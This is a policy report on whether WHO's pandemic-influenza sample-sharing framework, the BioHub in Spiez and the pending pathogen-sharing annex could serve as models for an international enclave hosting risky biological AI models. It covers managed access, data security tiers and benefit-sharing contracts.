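# WHO BioHub and Pathogen Benefit-Sharing Talks as Models for Hosting Biological AI Internationally

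## What an international host for biological AI would have to do

Biological AI models learn from biological data, such as genetic sequences or protein structures, to predict or design biological properties. Researchers use them to work out protein shapes, search for drugs and estimate how a virus may change. Most pose little danger, but a few that learn in detail how viruses infect people might help someone make a virus more dangerous. A number of biosecurity researchers want developers not to release those few to the general public. One suggestion is to host them in an enclave (health researchers say "trusted research environment"), a secure computing environment where approved users can work with sensitive data or models without removing them.

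The country where an enclave is located, the host state, has legal power over it, and scientists elsewhere may doubt that this country will let them in. Putting an intergovernmental body in charge might ease that doubt, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, is an obvious candidate. Its member states make their main decisions at a yearly World Health Assembly, and a secretariat in Geneva carries them out.

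WHO has experience with a related problem, sharing dangerous viruses between countries. Since 2011, its Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework has tied the sharing of influenza viruses to a portion of the vaccines companies make. The WHO BioHub, a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, stores pathogen samples and forwards them to other laboratories. WHO also supervises research on the last stocks of smallpox virus. In May 2025, the World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but its annex on pathogen sharing is still under negotiation. Governments did not design these arrangements for AI, so they are useful precedents only to the extent that an AI model resembles a virus sample.

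### What a released model gives away

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews what biological AI models have done so far. ESM3, which generates proteins, produced a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Evo 2, which was trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA, can write sequences as long as a small genome. Researchers used it and its predecessor to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Nobody has yet published the same result for a new human pathogen, and Chan and colleagues find that hands-on laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier. The worry is what the next models could do for people who already have that skill.

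The worry also applies to only a narrow range of tools. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, Carter and Butchello (2026) sort tools into four risk levels. The lowest includes a model that predicts whether two proteins will bind. The highest includes a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked by its developers against new laboratory measurements of how variants behave. Such a model could help both vaccine designers and attackers understand an emerging virus.

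Whether misuse is possible also depends on which parts of the model people can get. A model consists of its code, its training data and its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the code, the weights and enough computing power can run the model unsupervised, train it further, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. Developers do not seem to restrict their riskier tools more than others. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5% of the tools rated potentially dangerous were fully open source, and a tool's capability for misuse did not correlate with its accessibility.

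Instead of handing over a model's weights, a developer or host can keep them on a computer it controls and let users send requests through an interface. The host can then log requests, notice odd patterns, refuse some outputs and cut a user off. Carter and Butchello therefore set looser requirements for using a model through an interface than for possessing it. For a tool at their medium level, an identifiable user with a legitimate affiliation may send queries, but someone who wants the full model must also show a reason to use it. This approach is called managed access. Only users who meet stated criteria can use the model, and the criteria get stricter as the risk rises. Google DeepMind already does something similar, partly for commercial reasons, with AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures. Anybody can query it, but only academic and other noncommercial users can download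 the weights.

Interfaces can widen access too, since a laboratory without powerful computers or programming staff can still use the model. But they prevent users from inspecting and rebuilding the model, which peer reviewers and rival developers need to do. An enclave would be a compromise that lets users work directly on the weights, and even retrain them, inside a system that blocks downloading.

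These measures would not stop everyone. A RAND report, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, concludes that access controls might stop individuals with few resources, but states and other well-resourced groups might get around them. An enclave, even an international one, is a defence against poorly resourced individuals.

### Training data and the five levels

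Early evidence from a few models suggests that a host would have to secure training data as well as model weights. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main results. When the developers of ESM3 left viral proteins out of the training data, the model did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans), and their model was poor at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect people.

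Black and colleagues (some of whom also wrote the Bloomfield paper) then put data back. They fine-tuned Evo 2, training the finished model a little further, on sequences from human-infecting viruses (110 of them, according to Chan and colleagues). The retrained model beat the original at predicting sequences from human viruses it had not seen and at spotting SARS-CoV-2 variants that escape immunity. Chan and colleagues call the resulting ability modest. Leaving data out does weaken a model, but anyone who has both the weights and the missing data can undo much of the weakening.

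So Bloomfield and colleagues want to control newly created data before developers get them. Jaime Yassif, who writes for NTI on the same question, explains the limit to new data by arguing that most of the data future models need do not exist yet, and that pulling published sequences off the internet is unlikely to work and could hurt public health systems that rely on them.

The Biosecurity Data Level scheme sorts pathogen data into five levels by how much each type could add to a model's dangerous capabilities. The names echo laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated.

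| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Proposed technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, the vast majority of biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users under managed access | Audit logs, detection of unusual behaviour, limits on download volume, risk scoring, a record of the user's stated intent |
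| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals, such as host range and the ability to cross between species | Users with an accredited identity | The same, plus hardware keys and hidden watermarks in the data |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment in viruses from families likely to infect humans | Users with approval for the particular use | The same, plus an enclave, confidential computing, decoy data and risk scoring in real time |
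| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses come to exceed known natural strains in those traits | Users who pass screening beforehand | The same, plus provenance records, facial recognition and joint monitoring across institutions |

The enclave applies only at the top two levels. One of the controls listed there is confidential computing, which uses special hardware so that even a system's administrators cannot see the data it processes. But Bloomfield and colleagues concede that nobody has worked out how to keep data masked throughout real research, and that it may be impossible.

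They also acknowledge a larger uncertainty about whether functional data (laboratory measurements of what a mutation does) matter more than bare sequences, as the levels assume. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, material now at BDL-1 would belong at a higher level, and the scheme would cover far more ordinary science. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak. Somebody would therefore need the authority to decide which outbreaks qualify, and in an international system countries would have reason to fight over that authority.

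### One request, from application to output

Enclaves for health records commonly follow a checklist called the Five Safes: safe people, safe projects, safe data, safe settings and safe outputs. Suppose a virologist wants to know which mutations in a circulating virus could weaken an existing vaccine, and needs BDL-3 data to find out. The steps in this example come from the requirements that Bloomfield and colleagues set out.

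The researcher applies with her institution. The host confirms her identity, may ask her to take biosecurity training, and has both her and the institution sign a data access agreement (people). The agreement limits her to a project in the public interest and forbids unduly dangerous aims, and software may score the proposal for risk before anyone approves it (projects). The host then gives her only the variables she needs to answer her research question. Where it can, it gives her derived features, such as numerical summaries of sequences, instead of the sequences themselves (data).

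The researcher sends in her code instead of receiving the data files. The code runs on an isolated machine that accepts no connections from the internet and restricts what software she can install. Some enclaves keep a public log of every job (settings). When the job finishes, a human checker uses screening software to look for hazardous sequences, laboratory protocols or advice on making a virus more harmful in the results, and might then release a table of aggregate scores (outputs). If she trained a model on high-hazard data, its raw weights stay in the enclave.

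Bloomfield and colleagues point out that health researchers have made this work in OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States. They add that these successes did not involve large-scale AI training, which needs far more computing power. Checking outputs would probably be harder too. There are settled rules for judging whether a table of health statistics could identify a patient, but someone checking a biological design has to judge what a new sequence would do, which may be what the researcher is trying to find out.

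### Six jobs, and who could hold them

Hosting involves several tasks, which the virologist's request passed through. The six are holding the data and weights (custody), operating the computers, writing the rules, approving users, checking their use and outputs, and both paying for it all and answering for failures. One organisation can do all six, or several can divide them.

The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which works on detecting outbreaks and developing treatments, is not an enclave, but it already divides some of a host's jobs among different organizations. According to the government text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the state is contributing £100 million and an independent non-profit will run the lab. OpenAI and Anthropic are committing up to £200 million between them, largely in model credits, computing and trusted access to their models, which the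 lab does not own.

Bloomfield and colleagues instead want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write classification rules for all scientists, not only those with government grants. Researchers would first classify their own planned data, and institutional or regional committees would review the result by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying types of experiment itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The deadlines and appeals are a response to experience with the National Institutes of Health, whose committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data and whose refusals are hard to contest. Because small laboratories can't afford a secure enclave, Congress would also pay a public or private operator to build a shared one, and usage fees would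 help keep it running.

This is a national plan, and its proposers admit that it works in the long run only if every nation with significant biological research laboratories adopts similar rules. One country can publish data that another restricts, and open data cross borders freely. The proposers expect countries to agree on basic rules, citing biological weapons and the Human Genome Project as precedents, but they do not say which institution would organize this.

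Similar rules do not require a shared host, though. Twenty countries could each run an enclave under matching laws, much as they now run their own high-containment laboratories. The best argument for an international host concerns who gets admitted. In the version of the proposal published in *Science* in February 2026, from which Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) quotes, the researchers ask governments to ensure that biosecurity does not exclude scientists from less wealthy institutions or nations. Most countries will not build their own enclave, so their scientists would have to apply to one run by someone else. Participants in Carter and Butchello's study warned that some foreign users and developers could find it difficult to join a platform run by the US government. An international host would still face the hard question of how to judge applicants from very unequal institutions.

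An international host would also need data to host. The notes to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a March 2026 interview with two of the proposal's authors, stress American leadership on the grounds that most high-tier data originate in the United States. If that is right, an intergovernmental enclave might lack much of this data without American cooperation.

### Samples go out, models stay in

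Countries that supply biological material have long asked what they get in return. International law addresses this through access and benefit-sharing, which Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, defines as access to genetic resources and associated data on conditions agreed beforehand, with a fair share of the benefits for the provider. The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 recognises that states have sovereign rights over their genetic resources. Under its Nagoya Protocol, adopted in 2010, a user obtains the providing country's consent and agrees terms with it, which may cover royalties, joint research or other returns. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the Protocol simply as an exchange of benefits for the genetic resources of the Global South.

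This argument can extend to biological AI models because they are made from the same material. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees called such tools a condensed form of their training data. A country whose outbreak supplied the sequences could reasonably ask for a share in the model, and the model's host would face that claim.

The comparison with virus samples, which is this report's and not WHO's, fits less well for an enclave. The BioHub exists to distribute samples. A country deposits a sample, Spiez stores it, and a laboratory elsewhere receives it and works on it in its own facilities. An enclave keeps the model inside, brings users to it and releases only checked results.

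Once a sample has left Spiez, control depends on a contract and on the recipient's good faith, whereas an enclave's staff can watch every job and stop one halfway. The host's work on a shipment ends when the parcel arrives, but it must keep an enclave's machines and checkers working for as long as anyone uses the enclave, at considerable cost.

A country that shares a virus must trust the people who receive it, but a scientist who uses an enclave must also trust the people who run it, because they see her research plans. Another of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some scientists hesitate to identify themselves for fear of funding cuts or intimidation. An enclave user whose account is closed also loses all access, whereas a laboratory that already has a sample can keep working after a dispute with the supplier. A government that wants its own research capacity may regard enclave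 access as a poor substitute for having its own copy.

A thief needs only computers to run stolen model weights and copy them perfectly, whereas someone who steals a vial still needs a laboratory and the skill to grow what is in it.

### Has anyone proposed it?

A limited search found no formal proposal for WHO, or any other intergovernmental body, to host biological AI models, which is only weak evidence that none exists. Two related proposals involve coordination but not hosting. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that United Nations working groups and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons share information and develop common tests. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that an expert statement from London in April 2026 asked states for tiered oversight and coordinated screening of synthetic DNA orders. *Domestic frontier AI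 regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* does describe a multinational host, but it would be an American-led alliance hosting a general-purpose model. Users in member countries would either query a central model or get access through licensed national bodies that hold the weights.

The closest current project to an international host for biological AI belongs to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership that funds vaccine development. *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, by Carter and Olsen, describes an AI platform for vaccine design, with users around the world and stricter checks for its riskier tools. CEPI discussed the platform with WHO's regional office for Africa at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. However, CEPI is not an intergovernmental body, and technical development has only just begun.

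Governments have come closest to such a host in the talks on the Pandemic Agreement's unfinished annex, though those talks concern data. *The Federated Model* (2026), which the Africa Group of WHO member states proposed in July, would keep pathogen sequences on computers, called nodes, that the supplying countries control or choose. A researcher would register once, send an analysis to the node that holds the data, and get back results. Nobody would download the sequences, even in an emergency. This would work much like an enclave, but the motive is sovereignty and a fair return more than fear of misuse. Comparing the proposal with the American plan shows how widely the six jobs can be distributed.

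| Job | Bloomfield and colleagues' national plan | *The Federated Model* |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | The operator of a shared enclave | The supplying country, or a host it picks |
| Operating the computers | The same operator | Each node, with a central index that WHO runs |
| Writing the rules | The Pathogen Data Board | All parties to the treaty together |
| Approving users | The enclave, through access agreements | A single registration with the central catalogue; nodes may add terms |
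| Checking use and outputs | The enclave's checkers and software | Logs of every query, which an advisory group and a certification board review |
| Paying and answering for failures | Congress pays for construction and fees support operation | The host of the data answers for a breach |

WHO would hold very little under this plan. It would run the catalogue and sign contracts with manufacturers, and the parties would write the rules. The European Union has tabled a rival plan that leaves room for the open databases scientists already use. According to Cullinan (2026) in *Pandemic Talks*, the EU and others have objected that a centralised system could slow access. The July session adopted neither plan. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published in November, still gave the Assembly of May 2027 as the target.

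Even if the Africa Group prevailed, its text would not settle the most important question for AI, which is whether a developer could take away the weights of a model trained at a node. The text lists "model outputs" among the results that may leave, but does not specify whether these include weights. It claims that automated systems could not harvest sequences in bulk, because raw data never leave a node. But if weights may leave, a developer could take away much of what can be learned from the sequences without copying any of them. Bloomfield and colleagues would not allow this for their most hazardous data, and any international host would have to decide whether to do the same.

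## The influenza framework: virus samples exchanged for vaccines and money

The Africa Group and its opponents are arguing about an idea that WHO already applies to one kind of virus. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework (PIP Framework), companies that want samples of potentially pandemic influenza viruses promise vaccines or other help, and the industry also pays WHO a yearly sum. The terms are set before an outbreak, so nobody has to negotiate them during one. Governments agreed to the framework because Indonesia had stopped sending samples. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls it the "first and only functioning" global system of access and benefit-sharing for public health.

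### Indonesia's refusal

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus that occasionally infects people and often kills them. Indonesia found its first human cases in July 2005. Until the end of 2006, it sent all patients' specimens to two laboratories in WHO's influenza network, one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the other at Hong Kong University. Countries had by custom given their influenza viruses to the network without conditions for about fifty years. The network's laboratories tracked how the viruses were changing, and companies got them free to make vaccines.

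Indonesia's grievances built up during 2006. CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) summarises an article in which four Indonesian scientists and officials, including the health minister, gave their side. Foreign scientists had presented analyses of Indonesian viruses at meetings without permission. Others offered Indonesian colleagues co-authorship only when a manuscript was nearly finished. WHO guidance from March 2005 said network laboratories should ask the supplying country before publishing results or passing a virus to outsiders. Then a journalist confirmed to the officials that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from a virus Indonesia had supplied, and in January 2007 the government stopped sharing viruses. No country had lost more people to H5N1 by then. CIDRAP News' *System for global pandemic vaccine development challenged* (2007)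 quoted a WHO official as saying that no Indonesian virus had arrived since the end of 2006.

The officials' main complaint was that poor countries gave viruses away and companies in rich countries turned them into vaccines that the suppliers could not afford. WHO had also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared H5N1 samples without the suppliers' consent, according to Fidler's *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (2008). Indonesia responded by claiming what became known as viral sovereignty. As The Jakarta Post (2008) explained it, an affected country could still share its viruses, but it would decide who studies them, know where the samples go and receive part of the benefits.

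The legal case for this was plausible. Fidler points out that the influenza network did not rest on any treaty, and that the International Health Regulations then in force, WHO's binding rules on reporting disease, did not mention influenza. A revised version, in effect since June 2007, obliges countries to share "public health information". The United States argued that this included virus samples, while Indonesia argued that information means facts and not material. Indonesia also relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, but Fidler is more sceptical of that argument. Governments wrote the Convention to protect resources that a country has conserved and cultivated, whereas H5N1 was a virus that nobody in Indonesia had cultivated and everyone wanted to get rid of.

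That is a fair reading of the Convention's purpose, but it did not persuade Indonesia to resume sending samples. Neither did an American and Japanese offer of $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, produce and stockpile vaccine. Most developing countries supported Indonesia's position, according to *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (Sedyaningsih, Isfandari, Soendoro and colleagues, 2008). In May 2007, after last-minute negotiations, the World Health Assembly passed a resolution that recognised states' sovereign right over their biological resources. It also asked WHO to convene talks on a fairer system, and those talks took four years.

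### The bargain of 2011

The Assembly adopted the PIP Framework unanimously in May 2011. Its stated objective puts virus sharing and access to vaccines and other benefits "on an equal footing" (PAHO, *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses*). The framework applies only to influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic. It excludes seasonal influenza and all other pathogens (People's Health Movement, 2018).

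Indonesia got much of what it had asked for, though in a different form. It had wanted any use of its samples to benefit Indonesia. Under the Framework, companies instead make their promises to WHO, which would distribute the vaccines, and a country that supplies a virus has no claim on the company that uses it. Pooling the benefits means that a country's share need not depend on whether the next dangerous strain appears on its territory.

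The Framework is a resolution of the Assembly, not a treaty, so companies' legal obligations come from contracts. A sample usually starts at a National Influenza Centre, a laboratory recognised by WHO. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2023) counted 151 of these in 127 countries. The centre sends the sample to a WHO collaborating centre, a more specialised laboratory, and a WHO fund can pay for the shipping. These laboratories belong to the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS), which according to WHO processes more than 12 million samples a year. GISRS analyses viruses and prepares candidate vaccine viruses, which manufacturers use as a starting point for a vaccine.

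Every transfer of a potentially pandemic virus falls under one of two Standard Material Transfer Agreements, which are fixed contracts for transferring biological material. SMTA1 covers transfers between GISRS laboratories. SMTA2 is a contract between WHO and a recipient outside the network, such as a vaccine company or a university. Each shipment includes a notice informing the recipient that it must sign an agreement. The Influenza Virus Traceability Mechanism, an online database described in WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, meets Indonesia's demand to know where its samples went by letting anyone follow the material's movements.

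What an SMTA2 requires depends on the recipient. The model contract that WHO put before the Assembly in 2011 offers this menu:

| Recipient | How many commitments | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs | At least two | Donate 10% of pandemic vaccine output; reserve 10% for WHO at affordable prices; donate or reserve courses of antivirals; license technology to manufacturers in developing countries, on fair terms or free of royalties |
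| Makers of other pandemic products, such as diagnostic kits | One | Either of the licensing options; donate or reserve diagnostic kits; support laboratories in developing countries; support technology transfer |
| Universities, research institutes and other recipients | None | Consider contributing, for example through training or donations |

Two commitments of 10% each would total a fifth of a company's pandemic vaccine, but a footnote lets WHO negotiate within a range of 5 to 20%, and companies have settled near the lower end. Knowledge Ecology International (2023), a non-profit that works on access to medicines, found that most vaccine contracts combined an 8% donation with 2% reserved at affordable prices. No vaccine manufacturer had offered to license its technology. Companies have reason to prefer donations, since a donation uses part of one future production run, while a licence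 could create a lasting competitor. Without licences, the contracts have done little to help developing countries produce their own vaccines.

### The yearly payment

Companies that use GISRS and make influenza vaccines, diagnostics or drugs also pay WHO a combined $28 million a year, called the Partnership Contribution, whether or not there is a pandemic. To find out who should pay, WHO sends a questionnaire every year to existing contributors, companies and institutions that do influenza research and development, and everyone the database lists as having received virus material. According to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*, each company's share takes its "nature and capacities" into account, so a small manufacturer should pay less than a multinational.

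*World Health Assembly Pandemic Flu Framework Clears Committee* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2013) reported that about 70% of this money was planned for preparing for a pandemic and 30% for responding to one. Laboratories and surveillance were to get 70% of the preparedness money. Later budgets stayed close to that, with $19.4 million of the $30 million for preparedness in 2022 and 2023 going to laboratories and surveillance. The rest went to work such as helping regulators approve vaccines faster and planning how to deliver them. WHO keeps the response money in reserve, and the reserve had reached $76.7 million by June 2023.

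Individual projects are mostly modest. In 2025 the contribution helped Bhutan run training and pandemic simulations at five hospitals for more than 140 health professionals and partners, according to WHO's *PIP Update July-December 2025* (2026). Huvos acknowledges that the funds are limited and only supplement other sources. Still, they have reached 86 countries, none of which had to supply a valuable virus first.

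### One manufacturer's obligations

Suppose a new strain of H5N1 infects a farm worker. The national centre sends a specimen to a collaborating centre under SMTA1, and GISRS prepares a candidate vaccine virus from it. A vaccine company then asks for the virus. The company and its numbers are invented, but the duties come from the model contract and from the terms Knowledge Ecology International found most common.

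The company must sign an SMTA2 with WHO before it can keep and use the virus. In this contract, it chooses to donate 8% of its pandemic vaccine and reserve another 2% at an affordable price. It must handle the virus according to WHO guidelines and national biosafety rules. It may pass the virus on only to someone who also has an SMTA with WHO, unless WHO's Director-General allows an exception, and it must acknowledge the GISRS laboratories when it publishes results. Each year it fills in the questionnaire and pays its share of the $28 million. At least every four years, it reviews the contract with WHO to check that both could carry it out. All these requirements apply even if the strain never spreads.

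Now suppose it does, and the company's factories make 10 million doses a week. Each week WHO receives 800,000 doses free and can buy another 200,000 at the affordable price. The company sells the other 9 million to its usual customers. After 26 weeks WHO would have had access to 26 million doses, 20.8 million of them donated. The contract refers to "real time" production, so WHO's doses should leave the factory alongside everyone else's instead of after the company has filled rich countries' orders, and this timing may matter more to a poor country than the percentage.

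If the company fell behind, WHO could negotiate and then go to binding arbitration, on conditions both sides would have to agree on. The 2011 model leaves liability, termination and governing law for the parties to settle. It binds only WHO and the company, so the government of the country where the factory is located could still stop the doses with an export ban.

### What WHO has collected

WHO says it signed eight agreements with manufacturers of pandemic products in 2025, bringing the total to 19. These 19 agreements would give it access to more than 900 million vaccine doses, enough to give one dose to roughly one in nine people worldwide. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* puts the vaccine pledges at about 11% of future pandemic production. Including agreements with universities and research institutes, WHO has signed over 100 SMTA2s.

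Companies' commitments have probably grown less than the number of doses suggests. In mid-2023 WHO estimated that its contracts covered more than 420 million doses, or about 10% of future production. The number of doses has since more than doubled, while the share has risen by about one percentage point. If WHO calculated both figures in the same way, most of the increase comes from a higher estimate of how much vaccine the world could make. WHO also warned in 2023 that the number of doses would vary with newer technologies, so the percentage is the safer measure of how much companies have promised.

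Many companies have also not signed agreements. In 2022, only 44% of the 32 vaccine and antiviral manufacturers that WHO was tracking had done so. Some others have signed since then, but some of the recent agreements may be renegotiated contracts that replace earlier ones with the same companies.

The cash contributions have a longer record. Companies had paid $282.9 million by June 2023, including at least 97% of what they owed for each year from 2013 to 2021. But only 52% of the 2022 contribution arrived in the year of the invoice, and only 68% had arrived by the following June. WHO now gives the total as $350 million. If that total runs to the end of 2025, companies paid about $67 million after June 2023, out of about $93 million due (the rest of the 2022 contribution and three more years). The shortfall is close to one year's contribution. This estimate is rough because the total is rounded,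 but it fits a pattern in which most companies eventually pay, though WHO can't count on getting the money on time.

It is less clear how well the exchange secures viruses, which is what it was created to do. In WHO's 2022 count, four of the seven countries with human cases of animal influenza (57%) shared potentially pandemic viruses with GISRS, down from 80% a year earlier. With so few countries, one or two failed shipments could explain the difference, and COVID-19 had also disrupted influenza surveillance. Even so, the standing promise of benefits has not ensured that every country shares its viruses.

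### A promise that has not faced a pandemic

The yearly contribution has worked in practice, but the far larger commitment to supply vaccines has not been tested in a pandemic. The last influenza pandemic was in 2009, two years before the Framework, and COVID-19 did not trigger the contracts because they do not cover coronaviruses. So nobody knows whether companies would deliver on time, or whether governments would let them. In September 2025 WHO held an exercise in which participants practised allocating vaccines, drugs and tests in an imagined H5N1 pandemic. WHO's *Simulation exercise for influenza A(H5N1) response* says that the findings will inform its rules for global allocation, which it is still refining.

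A change in technology could weaken that promise before anyone tests it. An SMTA2 applies to biological materials that a company receives, but a pathogen's genetic code can also be shared as data, known as sequence information, and a manufacturer can order synthetic genes made from it. For some kinds of vaccine, including those based on messenger RNA, the sequence may be all a company needs to start. A company that never takes a sample from GISRS has no contractual reason to sign an SMTA2.

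In 2006 critics complained that Indonesia released the genetic data on its viruses only to a small circle of researchers. The government responded by having all its H5N1 sequences at the CDC and Hong Kong University placed in GenBank, a public database. A few months later it stopped sending virus samples. Publishing the sequences while withholding the samples made sense at the time, because vaccine makers needed the physical virus. Today Indonesia would give away much of its bargaining power by publishing the sequences.

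Member states have closed only part of this gap. According to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022), the Assembly amended SMTA2 in May 2019 so that, in certain circumstances, a company that uses virus material indirectly must also sign. That makes it harder for a manufacturer to avoid the contract by having somebody else handle the virus. But the company must still be using material from GISRS, directly or indirectly, so a firm working entirely from published sequences appears to remain outside the contract.

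The Partnership Contribution may be less exposed, because companies owe it for using GISRS, not for receiving a particular vial. WHO already sends its questionnaire to influenza developers that have received no vials. But a reluctant company could dispute whether reading a sequence from the network counts as using GISRS.

Negotiators could deal with influenza sequences in the new pathogen-sharing annex, where they are already debating what users of other pathogens' data should owe, but they have not decided whether influenza belongs there. When the Intergovernmental Working Group, which is drafting the annex, met in September 2026, a note beside the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" listed the exclusion of influenza viruses for further consultation. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that members removed the note during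 the week, but that the definition remains open to further consultation. It is therefore too early to treat the removal as a decision to include influenza.

Leaving influenza out would protect contracts that took years to sign, but it could preserve a system based on samples just as the rest of the world moved to one that also covered data. Bringing influenza in could close that gap, but WHO would have to work out how the new duties fit with the existing ones, and companies might delay signing until it did.

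### Would biological AI meet the same conditions?

WHO does not present the PIP Framework as a model for AI, so any lesson for AI is an inference. The most important of influenza's unusual advantages was that foreign laboratories could not get Indonesia's current H5N1 viruses anywhere else, so Indonesia could bargain by withholding them. Published sequences offer no such leverage over AI developers, who can train models on them without asking anyone. An exchange for biological AI would need an input that is still scarce, such as new laboratory measurements of how mutations change a virus, or the weights of an unreleased model.

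Countries with outbreaks might not own either of these. A well-equipped laboratory abroad can make the measurements once it has the virus, and if most hazardous data do originate in the United States, it would have a stronger bargaining position than a country like Indonesia. Fidler's objection to Indonesia's claim also seems weaker for laboratory measurements, because nobody cultivated H5N1 but somebody does pay for and carry out the measurements. A claim to control them therefore looks stronger, but it would favour whoever did the work, not necessarily the country where people fell ill. The Africa Group's nodes would restore some leverage to the supplying countries, though only over data they have not already published.

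The operators of an exchange also have to identify its users. WHO could track 32 vaccine and antiviral manufacturers, and a company that wants to sell a vaccine eventually has to submit it to a regulator, but someone who downloads a biological AI model may never sell anything. Only a limited number of developers have the resources to train a large model from scratch, but retraining an open one on extra viral data is much easier, as Black and colleagues' work on Evo 2 showed. If the weights are public, the operators have no practical way of finding everyone who owes something, whereas they could identify every user if the weights were kept inside an enclave.

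An enclave that identifies its users would not necessarily receive benefits from them. In an undated count, WHO had SMTA2s with 76 academic and research institutions, of which 29 had offered a contribution, mostly training. Universities would probably account for many of an enclave's users too. The influenza contracts suggest that an enclave should ask academic users to follow the rules on handling and onward transfer, and put the main financial obligations on developers that train commercial models with the hosted data.

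The intermediary may be the hardest part of the framework to reproduce. By 2006 GISRS's predecessor had moved viruses between countries for decades, yet it lost Indonesia's trust when, by Indonesia's account, scientists and laboratories ignored WHO's guidance. The remedy was to replace guidance with contracts and let the public trace shipments. An AI host could go further and log every use. But GISRS's users also need it every year to help update the seasonal influenza vaccine, so manufacturers have reason to stay on good terms with it even when no pandemic is in sight. Researchers who needed an enclave only in an emergency would have no such reason, and the enclave would have to earn their trust when a dispute would do the most damage.

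The yearly contribution would be the easiest feature to copy. Developers that use the host's data or models could split a fixed total, with larger firms paying more, whether or not an outbreak occurs. WHO's experience suggests that most would pay but many would pay late, so the host would need reserves. A counterpart to the vaccine pledge is harder to define. WHO can count and ship ten percent of a factory's doses, but an AI model produces nothing that is as easy to divide.

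## The WHO BioHub in Spiez: one state's laboratory serving WHO

The influenza contracts do not cover coronaviruses, so laboratories that wanted live samples of the COVID-19 virus mostly had to find a partner abroad and agree on terms for each transfer. WHO considers such deals inefficient and likely to leave some countries out. Its alternative is the BioHub, which uses fixed contracts for both deposits and requests. Participation is voluntary and does not depend on a treaty.

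WHO used an existing laboratory for the BioHub instead of building one. On 24 May 2021, its Director-General and Alain Berset, a member of the Swiss government, signed an agreement that put Spiez Laboratory at WHO's disposal. The laboratory's *Labor Spiez as Repository for the WHO BioHub Network* (2021) attributes the choice of site to its existing ability to handle viruses in risk groups 3 and 4, the two most dangerous classes, and to identify unknown ones. Williams, in *BioHub Network Aims to Advance Sharing of Pathogens for Research*, calls the agreement a memorandum of understanding, a document that records what each side intends to do and usually has less legal force than a treaty.

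### How Switzerland and WHO divide the work

In this host-state arrangement, Switzerland owns, staffs and secures the laboratory, while WHO supplies the contracts and coordinates transfers of pathogen samples. They divide the six jobs of hosting as follows.

| Job | Who does it in the BioHub |
|---|---|
| Custody | Switzerland, through Spiez Laboratory |
| Operating the facility | Spiez staff, who grow, test, sequence, store and pack the viruses |
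| Writing the rules | WHO, which drew up the contracts, terms of reference and safety criteria and consulted member states |
| Approving users | WHO, within the limits that the supplying country sets |
| Checking use and outputs | WHO reviews a laboratory's safety before a shipment; afterwards it relies mostly on the contract |
| Paying and answering for failures | Switzerland provides the laboratory; who would answer for an accident is less clear |

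A useful side effect of this division is that neither party fully controls the collection. WHO cannot send out a virus unless Spiez hands it to a courier, and Spiez does not decide alone which foreign laboratories qualify to receive one.

Liability is the main weakness of the BioHub arrangement. Switzerland has a related arrangement with roughly 15 WHO collaborating centres, which are existing institutions that do work for WHO. The Swiss Parliament's agenda, *Fragestunde vom 15.06.2026* (2026), lists a question from a member named Wyssmann about whether WHO, the centre, the canton or the Swiss state pays if such a centre causes an accident or infringes a patent. The same question would arise if a virus escaped from a BioHub shipment.

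### The Omicron sample from South Africa

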